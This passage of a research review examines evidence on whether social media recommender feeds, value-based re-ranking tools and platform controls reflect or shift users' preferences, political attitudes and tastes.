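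The sample wasn't representative, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the effect larger. More fundamentally, the experiment didn't test recommenders. It left everyone's feeds unchanged, and the six apps included web browsers and carried messages from friends. The results show that people use these apps more than they would choose to, but not how much of the excess comes from ranking.

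Reviewing later evidence in *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) warn against concluding that social media does more harm than good. They estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the benefit to users from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The effects on well-being are also small. Paying people to cut their use improved a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Deactivating Facebook for four weeks improved a similar index by the same amount, and in a five-week study of Facebook and Instagram the improvement was about 0.05.

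The review also proposes a way to tell engaging features from addictive ones, since both make people stay longer. If people chose in advance, they would keep the engaging features and do without the addictive ones. Short videos have become far more common since 2020, and Allcott and colleagues call for more research on this distinction.

### Conflicts within people and between them

How well engagement measures people's values seems to depend on the kind of engagement. Following an account and reposting are deliberate, and on X they matched people's values well. Replies matched less well, and time spent is a poor measure for anyone who pays to spend less time on a platform. So the problem lies more in which behaviours a platform counts, and how heavily it weights them, than in learning from behaviour.

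This complicates Brown's argument about second-order desires, which holds only if the desires people disown leave more traces in the data than the ones they endorse. On X, the disowned desires seem to have left fewer traces, because replies were rare, but the ranking gave each reply more weight. A company can change that weight, and X apparently has.

Conflict between groups would be harder to remove this way. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what that user said they wanted, hostility towards the user's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may dislike insults against their own side but still endorse insults against their opponents, so a feed that served everyone's considered preferences could still show each side attacks on the other.

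People can also be stuck on a platform because others use it. The 2026 review by Allcott and colleagues describes research by Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) in which users reported a benefit from social media when they considered it in isolation, but the overall effect turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use it. Someone may keep an account only because all their friends have one. Their daily visits then aren't evidence that they like the app or that they lack self-control, and better self-control wouldn't help them.

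None of these gaps between behaviour and values is evidence that a feed changed anyone's values. Epstein and colleagues measured people's values at about the same time as their feeds, and Milli and colleagues surveyed tweets at a single point in time. A woman who values kindness may reply to cruel posts for years and still value kindness just as much. The payments experiment did follow people over time and found that using an app less now leads to using it less later. That is a change of habit, and the participants' view of how much they ought to use their phones could have stayed the same.

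A feed that changed people's values might narrow the gap between what they value and what they engage with. Suppose that after years of quarrelling on X, the same woman came to care more about defeating her opponents than about being kind. Her replies would now express what she valued, and a study comparing her values with her behaviour would find them better aligned than before.

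## Whether user controls and stated values make better feeds

If clicks are a poor measure of what people value, a platform could ask people what they value and rank posts by their answers. That should work well if the measure is the only problem. But if people's wants conflict, the platform may still have to decide which to follow, as when someone requests a calmer feed in the morning and opens every alarming video that evening. Researchers have built feeds that follow stated values, and platforms have started to accept written instructions, so there is now some evidence on how much asking helps.

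### Ranking posts by stated values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a method in which a language model scores posts for the values they express and users decide how much each value counts. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the text, images and links of each post, along with definitions of Schwartz's 19 values and two example posts they had scored by hand. For each value, the model returned a whole number from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). On 4,562 posts people had also rated, the model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 points between a single human rater and the average of the others.

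Users then give each value a weight between −1, to see less of it, and 1, to see more. If $r_{iv}$ is the score of post $i$ on value $v$, and $w_v$ is the user's weight for that value, the post's total is

$$
s_i=\sum_v w_v\,r_{iv}
$$

The software sorts the posts by their totals and keeps the platform's own order for ties.

Suppose a woman gives caring a weight of 1, and gives tradition, rule-following and public safety 0.5 each. A post about neighbours cooking for a sick family scores 6 on caring and 0 on the rest, for a total of 6. A post demanding stricter policing of a historic square scores 0 on caring, 4 on tradition, 5 on rule-following and 5 on public safety, for a total of 0.5 × (4 + 5 + 5) = 7. The second post ranks higher, although caring matters most to her, because the weighted scores are added together. A post that touches several of her lesser concerns can therefore beat one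 that fully expresses her main one.

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) describe a browser extension of the same name that gives X users many more values to choose from. They started with 145 values from six lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a list of values for recommender systems. They dropped those that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content, and merged those that tended to occur in the same posts, which left 78. A smaller language model scores each post 0, 1 or 2 on the values the user has picked, and the extension combines scores and weights with the same formula. It reorders about 70 posts at a time, which takes five to ten seconds.

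Both systems only rearrange posts that X has already picked for the user. If X's ranking has removed nearly all posts about nature, the user will see few of them, no matter how much weight they give to nature.

### What users noticed and preferred

The value-alignment researchers first tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by one of their values. In March 2025, 141 American X users answered a questionnaire about their values. Each then compared two unlabelled feeds of posts from their own account, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they held strongly, and said which contained more of that value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. That is about what they would score if they recognised the right feed half the time and guessed the rest. They were right in 90% of trials for caring and 62% for independence of action, but did no better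 than chance for avoiding upsetting others.

In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved a single slider recognised their feed in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. After correcting for guessing, the rates were about 45% and 23%. Moving still more sliders made little further difference. Weighted sums may explain part of the drop, since a feed that serves several values at once may not strongly reflect any one of them.

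Both experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed, but neither measured which feed they preferred. Kolluri and colleagues came closer to measuring preference by interviewing 12 people who had tried Alexandria on their own feeds. Many welcomed the extra control, and ten preferred the full library to a shorter list of values. But the interviewees were comparing two versions of the same tool and knew which one they were using, so their answers are weak evidence of how either version would compare with X's ordinary feed.

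People also seem to work out what they want partly by looking at the feed their settings produce. One interviewee's first settings filled the feed with politics, so the interviewee changed them again. In a larger test, 257 people re-ranked their feeds an average of nearly seven times in about ten minutes. A one-time questionnaire would miss these corrections.

The values people say they hold also depend on which values they can choose from. Participants who had only one list gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more choice used narrower values instead, such as tolerance or compassion. That is plausible, but it means whoever writes the list influences the answers, much as a recommender influences clicks by choosing what to offer.

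These results fit the idea that feeds have been measuring the wrong thing. When people could move all 19 sliders, their settings broadly followed the values in their questionnaires, with an average correlation of 0.39, and the new feeds contained more posts about the welfare of others. But this all happened in a single session, so people had little time to act against their own settings. If users' wants conflict, problems should appear later, when they are tired and using a feed they designed while rested.

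### When instructions and behaviour disagree

On October 13, 2026, Meta announced Your Algorithm, a Facebook feature. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that users can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. They can also mark a post as interesting or not and explain why in their own words. A language model interprets what they write, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. Instagram already had a panel for adding or removing topics for its short videos, as RTTNews reported in *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*.

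Other controls differ mainly in how strictly the platform must follow them. Meta's *User Control* lists a word filter and a pause on suggested posts. Users of Threads, Meta's text-based app, can address a request to the algorithm in a public post, and the request applies for three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Trattner describes Instagram's reset and TikTok's topic settings.

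| Control | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | Takes requests in the user's own words | Behaviour still counts too |
| Threads, request to the algorithm | Shows more or less of a subject | Three days |
| Meta, snooze | Stops suggested posts | 30 days |
| Meta, hidden words | Hides posts containing chosen words | Misses posts that use other words |
| TikTok, Manage Topics | Adjusts how often a topic appears | Doesn't remove the topic entirely |
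| Instagram, reset | Clears past personalisation | Later behaviour personalises the feed again |

Facebook adds the written request to existing signals, such as what the user watches. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), which comes from a marketing company, notes that Meta's announcement gives no formula for weighing the request against those signals. According to an older Meta statement quoted by Social Media Today, the "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons for short videos would temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of a video and others like it.

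A hypothetical example shows why the formula matters. Suppose a platform scores disaster videos at 0.60 and local news at 0.50, based on a man's predicted behaviour. He asks for fewer disaster videos, so the platform subtracts 0.20 from their score, and they fall below local news at 0.40. Over the next week he opens several anyway, and the predicted score rises to 0.75. The platform still subtracts 0.20 because of his request, but disaster videos now score 0.55 and rank above local news again.

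Whether that is a failure depends on why he opened the videos. If he had changed his mind, the feed was right to adapt to what he watched. But if he was giving in to the habit he had asked for help with, the feed gave his impulse more weight than his considered request. Viewing data alone can't distinguish the two, so even with his instruction added to the formula, the system still has to infer what he wants.

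Trattner proposes treating requests to see less of a topic differently from requests to pause or remove it. The first kind can stay flexible, but the platform should honour a pause or removal for the stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article shouldn't count as a change. Users who change their minds can still reverse the choice, but they have to go to the settings to do so. This resembles the time limits in the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, where changes took effect only the next day.

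European law doesn't yet go that far. According to Trattner, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Guidelines from 2025 on protecting minors recommend that feedback have lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

### What it costs to train a feed

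Even without a working control, people can steer a feed through what they click and skip. Shirali calculates when this is worth the effort. In his earlier example, a woman wants calm music while she works but also likes a distracting singer. Suppose, as before, that she listens to the singer for 20 minutes at a time and to calm music for five. Suppose also that, on reflection, she values each calm recommendation at 10 points and each recommendation of the singer at 8. The platform starts by recommending the singer because most listeners want that.

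If she always accepts, she gets 8 points each time. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and 10 points each time afterwards, because in this model a single refusal identifies her as someone who wants calm music. Let $\gamma$ be the weight she gives to each recommendation relative to the one before it. Refusing is worthwhile when

$$
\frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma}>\frac{8}{1-\gamma},
\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad
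\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>\frac{10}{10-8}=5
$$

Her effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly how many recommendations ahead she considers. It has to be more than five. If the singer were worth 9.5 points to her, it would have to be more than 20, although she would also lose less by giving in.

A button for showing disinterest shortens this horizon, but it helps least with the content that is hardest to put down. If pressing it loses her half a point, the horizon in the first case falls only from 5 to 4.25. If the singer held her for six minutes instead of 20, it would fall to about 1.9. The button lets her signal what she wants while still accepting the singer some of the time, but the longer each acceptance lasts, the less often she can accept without making the singer the better choice for the platform.

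Training probably takes longer in practice than the model implies, because Shirali assumes that the platform knows how each type of listener behaves and that users know what each item is worth to them. He also holds a user's intentions fixed for the session, though the same woman may want the singer when she gets home. In *Tasteply*, Choi and Lee (2026) tested a feed that separates such situations, so that users can switch between, say, browsing for fun and looking for information. One of their five participants, all researchers in human-computer interaction, recalled that a brief look at a niche interest had caused it to keep appearing in unrelated sessions.

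People try to train their feeds. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analysed the behaviour of 657. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no new information. The songs were random throughout, so differences between the groups couldn't come from better or worse recommendations.

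Participants who believed that likes and dislikes counted most used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who believed that listening time did. This difference alone might only mean that the message reminded them of the buttons. The other comparison is stronger evidence, because people who expected personal recommendations behaved differently on almost every measure from people who didn't, even though both groups received equivalent messages about the algorithm. Nearly half of the participants also said that they adjusted their behavior in this way on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

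The experiment couldn't test whether these efforts work, because nothing the participants did changed the songs they heard. They also expected their reward within minutes, while a person training a real feed may wait weeks and never learn which click made the difference. But their behaviour adds another problem for revealed preference, since listeners may skip songs they enjoy. If the platform changes its formula, or users change their theory of how it works, users' clicks will change even if their tastes stay the same.

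### Sincerity, echo chambers and unused settings

People may set their sliders to look good, if only to themselves. The choices in Alexandria give this some support, since the values people most often raised included knowledge, usefulness and wisdom, which a person would list to impress a researcher. But the value with the highest average weight in the full library was cheerfulness, and over 40% of participants lowered collectivism. The match between sliders and questionnaires can't settle the question because both are self-reports.

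Choices that involve money are better evidence of what people value. People in the screen-time experiment wanted payment to give up their time limits, and in the comparison of actual and ideal preferences, people were more willing to pay for recommendations based on their ideals. Both results suggest that at least some stated ideals are sincere.

A longer trial could give people a value-ranked feed for several months and let them switch back to the ordinary one easily. Kolluri and colleagues list as an open question whether people would switch back. Those who did might have learned what they really wanted, or they might have given in to temptation. Asking them why they switched, and offering to lock their choice for a month, would help distinguish these explanations.

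Ranking by a user's sincere values could also make feeds worse by hiding whatever the user disagrees with. In the value-alignment experiments, each feed showed only the top 20 of roughly 200 to 270 posts, so a user who gave tradition a negative weight could easily lose every post that expressed it. Both research teams raise this danger, but neither measured it. The closest evidence is the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced only the hostility directed at the user's own side.

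So asking people doesn't seem to end this conflict. The value-alignment researchers suggest limiting how far a user can raise or lower a value relative to the rest of the population, or favouring posts that people with opposing values both appreciate. Either rule would override part of what users asked for, based on what they and others might need to see. A platform that adopted one would again have to justify choosing on users' behalf.

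Controls also do nothing for people who don't use them, so, as Trattner observes, better controls can't replace safe defaults for them. The trials give little evidence of how many people would use controls on their own, because the researchers paid participants to try the tools. Changes to the ranking itself, such as the penalties on preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues tested in simulation, would reach everyone.

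People who don't steer their feeds can also make steering harder for those who do. In the music example, suppose every listener would rather work to calm music, but some accept the singer whenever the platform offers it. A platform that considers only the next recommendation and has no data on a new listener predicts five minutes from calm music. If 26% of listeners accept the singer, it predicts an average of 0.26 × 20 = 5.2 minutes from the singer, so it offers everyone the singer first. The other 74% then have to refuse something that no listener, on reflection, wanted. A platform that planned further ahead would offer the singer first at an even lower acceptance rate, because the first offer also reveals who accepts.

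## Whether feeds change political attitudes

Many randomised experiments have tested whether feeds change political attitudes. Large trials on Facebook and Instagram changed what people saw for months but left their opinions much the same, while smaller trials on X shifted them. Most of this difference comes from what each trial altered and what its participants had been seeing before it began.

### Switching the algorithm off

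In late 2020, around the US presidential election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' usual feed with a chronological one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a news item from Princeton SPIA, where Guess works.

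The switch led people to spend much less time on both platforms and to see more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change over three months in political knowledge, in polarisation over issues or in *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other.

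Two related trials on Facebook found no measurable effect on users' attitudes. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from users' feeds for three months. Those users saw far less political news and ended up knowing less about current events. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports the other trial, in which researchers cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and measured eight attitudes.

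Meta worked with the academics on these trials. According to Princeton SPIA, it could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. A more specific problem is that Facebook didn't run its normal algorithm throughout. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that after the election the company made temporary emergency changes to slow false claims of voter fraud. So for part of the trial, the researchers were comparing a chronological feed with an algorithm set to limit misinformation more than usual.

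The trials found no statistically significant change in affective polarisation. They could detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations or more, so any average effect was probably smaller than that.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the opposite change, making recommendations more partisan. They built a video site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and controlled which ones it recommended. In four experiments on two political issues, nearly 9,000 people chose what to watch from either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions in the short term. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' audit of YouTube used bots, so it couldn't measure changes in opinion.

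Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with those who blame algorithms for polarisation. That seems fair for the claim that YouTube quickly radicalises large numbers of people. But they acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of long exposure, such as the slow change over many sessions that Russell describes, or effects on small vulnerable groups. If slanted recommendations radicalised one viewer in a thousand, a study of this size would include about nine such people, too few to noticeably change the average.

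### Moving hostile posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and the effects of some changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it showed users fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, instead changed only the amount of one type of content in users' feeds on X.

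The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports two experiments in which a browser extension re-ranked feeds in real time for a week during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529, it inserted extra hostile posts. Each experiment had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

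Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, but they come from two separate experiments that changed exposure in opposite directions and found opposite effects. Participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no effect of the extension.

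The second effect is surprisingly large. The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in the first experiment and raised it by 23% in the second. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, the extra posts should have made them about half a degree colder. The interval for the second effect is wide enough to include that figure, so the results don't establish that adding hostile posts has a stronger effect than removing them.

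It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. While scrolling, people shown fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those shown more reported 5 points more. In the final survey, the differences in anger were no longer significant. The difference in warmth remained, but that survey came only a day after the trial.

Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a much longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). For up to six months around the same election, their browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people. Each person received either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which included changes such as favouring constructive posts or adding news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. Averaged over the five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in participants'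 warmth towards the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees.

That is weak evidence on its own. The researchers had listed ten outcomes in advance. If the rankings affected none of them and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test. They found no effect on empathy for opponents or support for political violence. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, and the size of the effect is consistent with other trials. Stray and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Levy in which subscribing to outlets from the other side on Facebook narrowed the gap by about 1 degree. In their own trial, participants with the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

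The Facebook trials could easily have missed an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, which is about as small as they could detect. The two sets of results are compatible if feeds have a small effect on how people feel about their opponents. The gap in warmth between American parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so the best of these re-rankings would undo a few years' growth. That growth began well before feeds existed, so feeds can't have caused all of it.

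### Switching the algorithm on

Everyone in the Meta trials had been using the platforms' algorithms, perhaps for years. If the algorithms had shaped their opinions, a few months without them might not reverse the effect. To test this, researchers need people whose feeds are still chronological. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found such people on X, which in 2023 let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed.

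The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement, and 4,965 people completed the study. Of these, 3,759 (76%) had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. They could therefore test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, in each case comparing people who switched with people who kept the feed they started with.

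The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and kept it. Differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
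| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.21. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person who switched it on would be more conservative than about 55% of those who didn't. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

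Neither switch had a detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. This does not necessarily contradict the trials that re-ranked hostile posts. The margin of error is roughly 0.035 standard deviations either way, again wide enough to hide an effect as small as the one in the six-month trial. Switching between X's two feeds is also much less targeted than removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts.

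The content of the feeds fits the direction of the shift. Participants could install an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

### Why switching off reveals so little

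Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and some users start following those accounts. If these users later turn the algorithm off, the accounts stay in their chronological feeds. In the study, people who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists afterwards. Posts by conservative accounts made up about 24% of their chronological feeds, compared with 15% for people who had never switched, so switching back would not have restored their original feeds. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as before.

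A little algebra shows why this blinds a switch-off trial to past influence. Let $r$ be the effect on opinion of the ranking a person sees now, and $f$ the effect of whatever earlier ranking left behind, such as new accounts. Switching the algorithm on adds both, while switching it off removes only the first:

$$
\text{effect of switching on}=r+f,\qquad \text{effect of switching off}=-r
$$

The estimates on the overall index were 0.124 for switching on and 0.017 for switching off. That puts $r$ at −0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero, and $f$ at about 0.14. On these figures, an algorithm could have moved every user by 0.14 standard deviations, and a trial that only switched it off would still find nothing. The Meta trials had exactly this design. (The sum assumes that both groups of users respond alike, which may be false.)

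The algebra doesn't show what lasting change the feed made. It may have changed which accounts people follow, but people who were persuaded may also simply have stayed persuaded. The evidence for the first explanation is only suggestive, because the researchers randomly assigned feeds, not follows. The share of people following any conservative account was only 3.7 percentage points higher, while views of Zelensky moved by 7.4 points. New follows could explain a shift that large only if many people who already followed conservatives added more of them, or if the posts also influenced people who never followed anyone new.

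Following different accounts can move opinions by about as much as X's algorithm did, at least when people have a reason to pay attention. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45. The researchers encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. The strongest encouragement was $20 for passing a quiz every two weeks about the creators' non-political content. People offered this incentive ended up about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal on policy than people offered the same incentive to follow creators who avoided politics. Part of that gap arose because the second group became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues suspect that the quizzes led this group to use social media more at a time when right-leaning content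 was doing well there.

If the influence comes from the accounts people follow, leaving a platform should have more effect than changing its ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. But that study's polarisation index included how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party, which would probably change when they stopped using Facebook even if their opinions did not.

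### How firm the asymmetry is

The switch-on experiment is the smaller of the study's two parts, with only 1,206 people, so its estimates are imprecise. The true effect on views of Zelensky could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 13 points. Statistically significant estimates from small samples also tend to be larger than the true effects.

The asymmetry itself looks sturdier than the exact numbers. The published estimates and p-values imply standard errors of about 0.043 for switching on and 0.023 for switching off. If the two effects were equal and opposite, their sum would be zero. It is 0.141, with a standard error of about

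$$
\sqrt{0.043^2+0.023^2}\approx 0.049
$$

which puts it nearly three standard errors from zero. The switch-off group was also large enough to rule out a reversal anywhere near 0.12, so its null result isn't a matter of too few people.

A harder problem is that participants chose their original feeds. People on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The results held after reweighting the groups to match on such traits. But people who turn an algorithm off may also differ in ways no survey recorded, such as wanting more control, and might react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the asymmetry.

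Noncompliance and dropout are smaller concerns. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and data from the extension confirmed this for 89% of those who installed it. Noncompliance would mostly make the measured effect smaller, and the estimates for those who complied were similar. About 22% of people who completed the first survey didn't complete the second, and this rate was almost identical for the two assigned feeds. The researchers calculated Lee bounds, which show how far the results could move if the extra dropouts from one group had all held extreme views, and concluded that dropout didn't drive the findings.

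These results don't show how other platforms affect political attitudes. In 2023, X's ranking favoured conservative posts for both Democrats and everyone else, and a ranking that boosted both sides equally might have no average effect. The Meta trials also can't establish whether Facebook's algorithm ever changed opinions. Testing that would require a trial that turned the algorithm on for Facebook users who had not already spent years with it.

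### What ranking does to the supply of posts

All of these trials changed individual users' feeds and left the rest of the platform as it was, so they miss any effect that ranking has on what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes ranking by engagement as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the posts available to everyone gradually change. Milli and colleagues made a similar point about the Meta trial, using the economists' term "general equilibrium" for effects that appear only when everyone adjusts.

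A trial could miss most of the effect of engagement ranking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 10 in every 100 posts on a platform are hostile before it introduces the ranking. Creators then learn that hostility spreads, and the share rises to 20. The ranking favours hostile posts, so the algorithmic feed shows 24. Researchers who give some users a chronological feed will compare 24 with 20 and report a difference of 4. Without the ranking, everyone would have seen 10, so the full effect is 14 and the trial has measured less than a third of it.

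The trials offer only hints about whether creators have responded like this. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. On that evidence, a creator in 2024 had more reason to start posting about politics than to become hostile. X's algorithm showed posts from news organisations far less often, so those organisations had reason to change their style or leave.

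The same reasoning applies to remedies. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would do more good if a whole platform adopted them, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively, and because less polarised users share less polarising content. The researchers also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that 1.5 degrees is too low, but they don't show by how much.

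Researchers can also study the whole system by simulation. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a model in which a chronological feed consistently made the debate less segregated, although the trial on X had found no effect on individuals' polarisation. Both results can be true, since people may encounter their opponents more often without liking them any better. The simulated result is only as reliable as the model, though. A direct test would randomly assign entire communities to a new ranking, so that people who post and their readers get the same treatment. X's recent cut in the weight of replies might have served as a rough substitute if the company had published data on what people posted before and after.

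### From attitudes to values

Users' attitudes on X shifted on particular matters, such as an investigation or a foreign president, but their party loyalty did not change. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) quotes Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, who interprets this as a shift in positions within frameworks that people already held. The algorithm may have changed which issues they prioritized and how they interpreted events.

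New information could explain such shifts without any change in values. A woman who has always cared about her neighbours' safety may make crime her top priority after seven weeks of posts about burglaries, then give it less priority if she sees figures showing that burglaries have fallen. Views of Zelensky or the Trump investigations also depend heavily on what people believe has happened. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether changed beliefs explained the changed opinions, so their results don't meet Freitas-Groff's demand for evidence that feeds change what people want even when their information stays the same.

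Stable party loyalty doesn't prove that people's values stayed the same. Many people keep the same party for life while their aims change, and seven weeks is a short time to expect anyone to leave their party. A better test would be to give people a values questionnaire such as Schwartz's before and after, along with questions about the disputed facts.

The creator experiment comes somewhat closer to measuring a change in values. Participants who followed the progressive creators also changed their broader beliefs about how the economy and politics work. When they chose causes for donations in January, after the incentives had ended, they favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than the comparison groups did. These choices are better evidence of changed values than survey answers are, but they may still reflect an old concern for fairness combined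 with a new belief about who is being treated unfairly.

The direction of the shift on X also gives little support to Russell's claim that recommenders change people to make them predictable. No one measured whether the users became easier to predict. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi gives a simpler explanation in comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain: the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which in this setting happened to be more conservative, and opinions moved as a by-product.

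## Whether recommendations change tastes and habits

A recommendation can change how much people say they liked something they have already watched. Adomavicius and colleagues found this in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In two of them, participants watched television programmes and rated them straight afterwards. Their ratings shifted towards the rating the recommender had displayed, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The shift increased linearly with the change in the displayed rating, and it depended on how reliable participants thought the system was.

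Anchoring makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but the system displays a predicted rating of five, which moves the viewer's rating a quarter (an invented figure) of the way towards five. The viewer reports 3.5, so the system appears to be off by 1.5 stars when it was off by two. If engineers then train the system on that 3.5, its own error becomes part of its data about the viewer.

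An apparent change of preference can reflect new information, different options, a habit or a real change in what someone wants. The anchoring experiments fit new information best, since people gave more weight to a system they trusted. Someone unsure whether a programme deserved three stars or four might reasonably treat the prediction as a hint. The viewers may also have enjoyed the programme just as much as they would have anyway and only rated it differently. This second explanation is harder to apply to later work. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a talk summary from a Dutch management research institute, reports that displayed recommendations also affected how much people were willing to pay. But people can pay more because they expect higher quality, and ratings given minutes after a programme can't show a lasting change of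 taste.

### Narrower listeners, a more varied audience

Field experiments can follow what people do over weeks. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in spring 2019, everyone saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their own age group, gender and country.

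The personalised shelf raised the number of podcasts streamed per person by 29%. All of the increase came from people who would not have tried a podcast from the popular list. People who would have listened either way streamed slightly fewer podcasts.

Personalisation also made each listener's podcasts less varied and the whole audience's more varied. Holtz and colleagues measured individual variety by entropy,

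$$
H=-\sum_c s_c\ln s_c
$$

where $s_c$ is the share of a person's listening in category $c$. It is zero for someone who listens to a single category and rises as listening spreads out. Average entropy was about 11.5% lower among listeners with the personalised shelf. To measure variety across people, the researchers compared each listener's mix of categories with the average mix, and those differences were 6% larger.

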